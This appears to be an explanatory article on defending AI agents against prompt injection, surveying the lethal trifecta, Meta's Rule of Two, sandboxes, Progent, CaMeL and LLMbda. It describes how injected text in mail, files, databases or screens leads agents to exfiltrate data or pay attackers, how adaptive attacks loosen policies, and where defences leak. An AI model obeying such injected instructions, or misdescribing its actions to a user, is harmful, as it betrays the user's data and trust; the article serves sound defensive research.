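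In June 2025, Willison called the combination of private data, untrusted content and external communication the "lethal trifecta". An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, find something worth stealing and send it out. Removing any one of them prevents this kind of theft. The inbox assistant needs private data and untrusted content, so its ability to send anything is the obvious one to remove. A separate assistant that never reads incoming mail could send messages for the user.

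Besides stealing data, an injected instruction can do damage that needs no outgoing connection, such as deleting every email. Meta's Agents Rule of Two, from October 2025, covers this by counting the ability to change things or communicate externally as a single property. Under the rule, an agent may have at most two of the three properties in one session unless a person supervises it.

A sandbox limits which files and network addresses an agent's programs can reach. The operating system or other ordinary software enforces the limit, so even an injection that has completely taken over the model can't get past it unless the sandbox has a gap. In EchoLeak, for example, the data could leave only because Aim Labs found a way past both of Microsoft's restrictions on Copilot's answers.

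Rules about whole sites are also coarse, because the same site may let an agent both read a page and post a message. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (2026) describes a system called COBRA that uses approved maps of a site to tell such operations apart. The paper still lists the meaning of free-form content as an open problem. For example, a rule that allows the agent to post a comment may not detect a password in it.

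Progent's developers report that it cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%. A language model writes Progent's rules and can loosen them as the agent works, so Narisetty and colleagues designed an adaptive attack to make that model authorise a harmful action. They tested it on part of AgentDojo with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. Standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time.

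Most of the twelve defences in Nasr and colleagues' study did far worse under adaptive attack. But the adaptive attack here was a single handwritten one, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its milder wording also made the agent less likely to obey it. The defence also reduced the share of user tasks completed under standard attacks from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls.

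### Asking the user first

When rules aren't enough to determine whether an action is legitimate, the application can ask the user. This suits actions that are rare and hard to undo, such as paying someone new. Claude already does this with Gmail messages, unless the user has told it not to.

User confirmation allows some tasks that strict rules would block. *Bounded Agents* (2026) tested permission rules on AgentDojo with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The rules reduced utility by 8.6 percentage points even with a simulated person approving actions that needed only consent. The simulated person reads every request and never gets tired, so the test can't measure how much protection approval gives in practice.

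The usual worry is approval fatigue, in which people who face constant requests start to approve them all. CaMeL's designers, Willison, and Narisetty and colleagues all raise it, but none measured it. Breitinger and colleagues cite older research on automation bias, the tendency to check an automated result less carefully than one's own work, but they did not run their own study of examiners.

Users may stop reading approval requests if almost all of them are harmless. Suppose an assistant asks for approval 20 times a day and one request in 10,000 comes from an injection. The user will see a malicious request about once every 500 days, so approving everything without reading it will almost always be the right decision. Asking less often would make each request more noticeable. Showing the actual recipient and message would also help, because a model that has followed an injection may describe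 the action misleadingly.

Claude Code's auto mode saves the user many interruptions, but it again relies on a trained classifier for a security decision. A classifier can make mistakes that a fixed rule about recipients can't, and Rehberger's attack on auto mode shows that this difference matters.

### What the guarantees cover

CaMeL guarantees control-flow integrity, which means the agent can carry out only sequences of actions that the program already contains. Outside text can still influence which of the existing branches the program takes and change the values the program uses. The policies are meant to catch dangerous values.

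A stronger property, noninterference, says that untrusted input makes no difference to protected actions. Let t be the trusted input, and let u and u′ be any two pieces of untrusted text. For the protected actions A, noninterference requires, roughly, that

P(A | t, u) = P(A | t, u′)

In the inbox example, the newsletter's arrival would not change the probability that the assistant sends the agenda to any given address. Garby and colleagues proved a version of this property for LLMbda, a small programming language they designed for agents, and checked the proof by computer. Their version does not cover whether a program finishes, so an attacker might still be able to stop the assistant from completing its work.

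CaMeL has no comparable proof, and Garby and colleagues found gaps in its tracking. Suppose a program changes a value only if the user's bank balance is low. If the value stays the same, it reveals that the balance isn't low, but CaMeL doesn't label the value as secret because it labels only changes that happen. CaMeL also reruns failed programs from outside the part of the system that tracks labels. Whether each run fails can reveal a little about secret data, and enough runs could reveal all of it.

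The LLMbda proof applies only if the developer labels every source of data correctly and places a check on every sensitive tool. The program must also not contain an endorsement, a command that declares a piece of untrusted data trustworthy. Garby and colleagues included endorsements because some tasks are impossible without them, and their agent may write them into its program before it reads any outside text.

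They tested this agent on the banking tasks with three models. Without attacks, it completed 65% to 75% of the tasks. Attacks succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. Most were easy for this kind of design to stop because, in 97 of the 144 combinations of task and attack, the attacker needed an action that the user's task would never require. Writing the program in advance was normally enough to block those attacks. The other 47 combinations are a better test of the labels, and both successful attacks came from one of them.

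A guarantee that holds for one agent may also fail when several agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which a main agent passed requests to a database agent and a messaging agent, each protected by CaMeL. The user asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants, and the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider. The main agent put the summary, including the injected instruction, into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and planned the extra email.

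Their remedy is to send instructions and data between agents separately and to keep the labels on the data. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately, and never with the remedy. The attacks came from a fixed set, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence, so the average mostly reflects how much older models benefit.

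### What restrictions leave open

These systems label the user's message as trusted, but Narisetty and colleagues point out that this is wrong when the user has pasted in somebody else's text. An injected instruction in that text would reach the privileged model with the user's full authority.

Restricting actions also doesn't prevent false text. The newsletter could cause the quarantined model to write in its summary that the colleague wants the agenda sent to the garden shop. The assistant would take no forbidden action, but the user might then send the agenda themselves. CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude such cases from its protections. Showing the source of each statement in the summary might help the user notice, since a colleague's request should not come from a newsletter.

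An attacker may also achieve their goal through actions the plan allows. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. By misleading the model that reads the screen, an attacker can send the agent down a branch that the planner wrote for a harmless purpose, such as closing a pop-up. The researchers tried checking the screen against the page's underlying code and consulting a second model, but neither stopped the attacks reliably without also blocking legitimate behaviour. Policies help less here than with email, because a click at a given point on a screen has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

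The hardest cases are tasks in which the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document. Both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent came from a task in which the user asked it to make the payment described in a text file. The attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request, so the agent made the attacker's payment by following the user's instruction. One attack in CaMeL's original evaluation succeeded in the same way.

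Without endorsements, the LLMbda agent blocked this attack, but it couldn't have paid a genuine bill from a file either. The labels correctly recorded that the payment details came from the file, but they would have been the same for a genuine bill. To tell the two apart, the agent needs other information, such as a list of suppliers the user has paid before or a record of who last changed the file.
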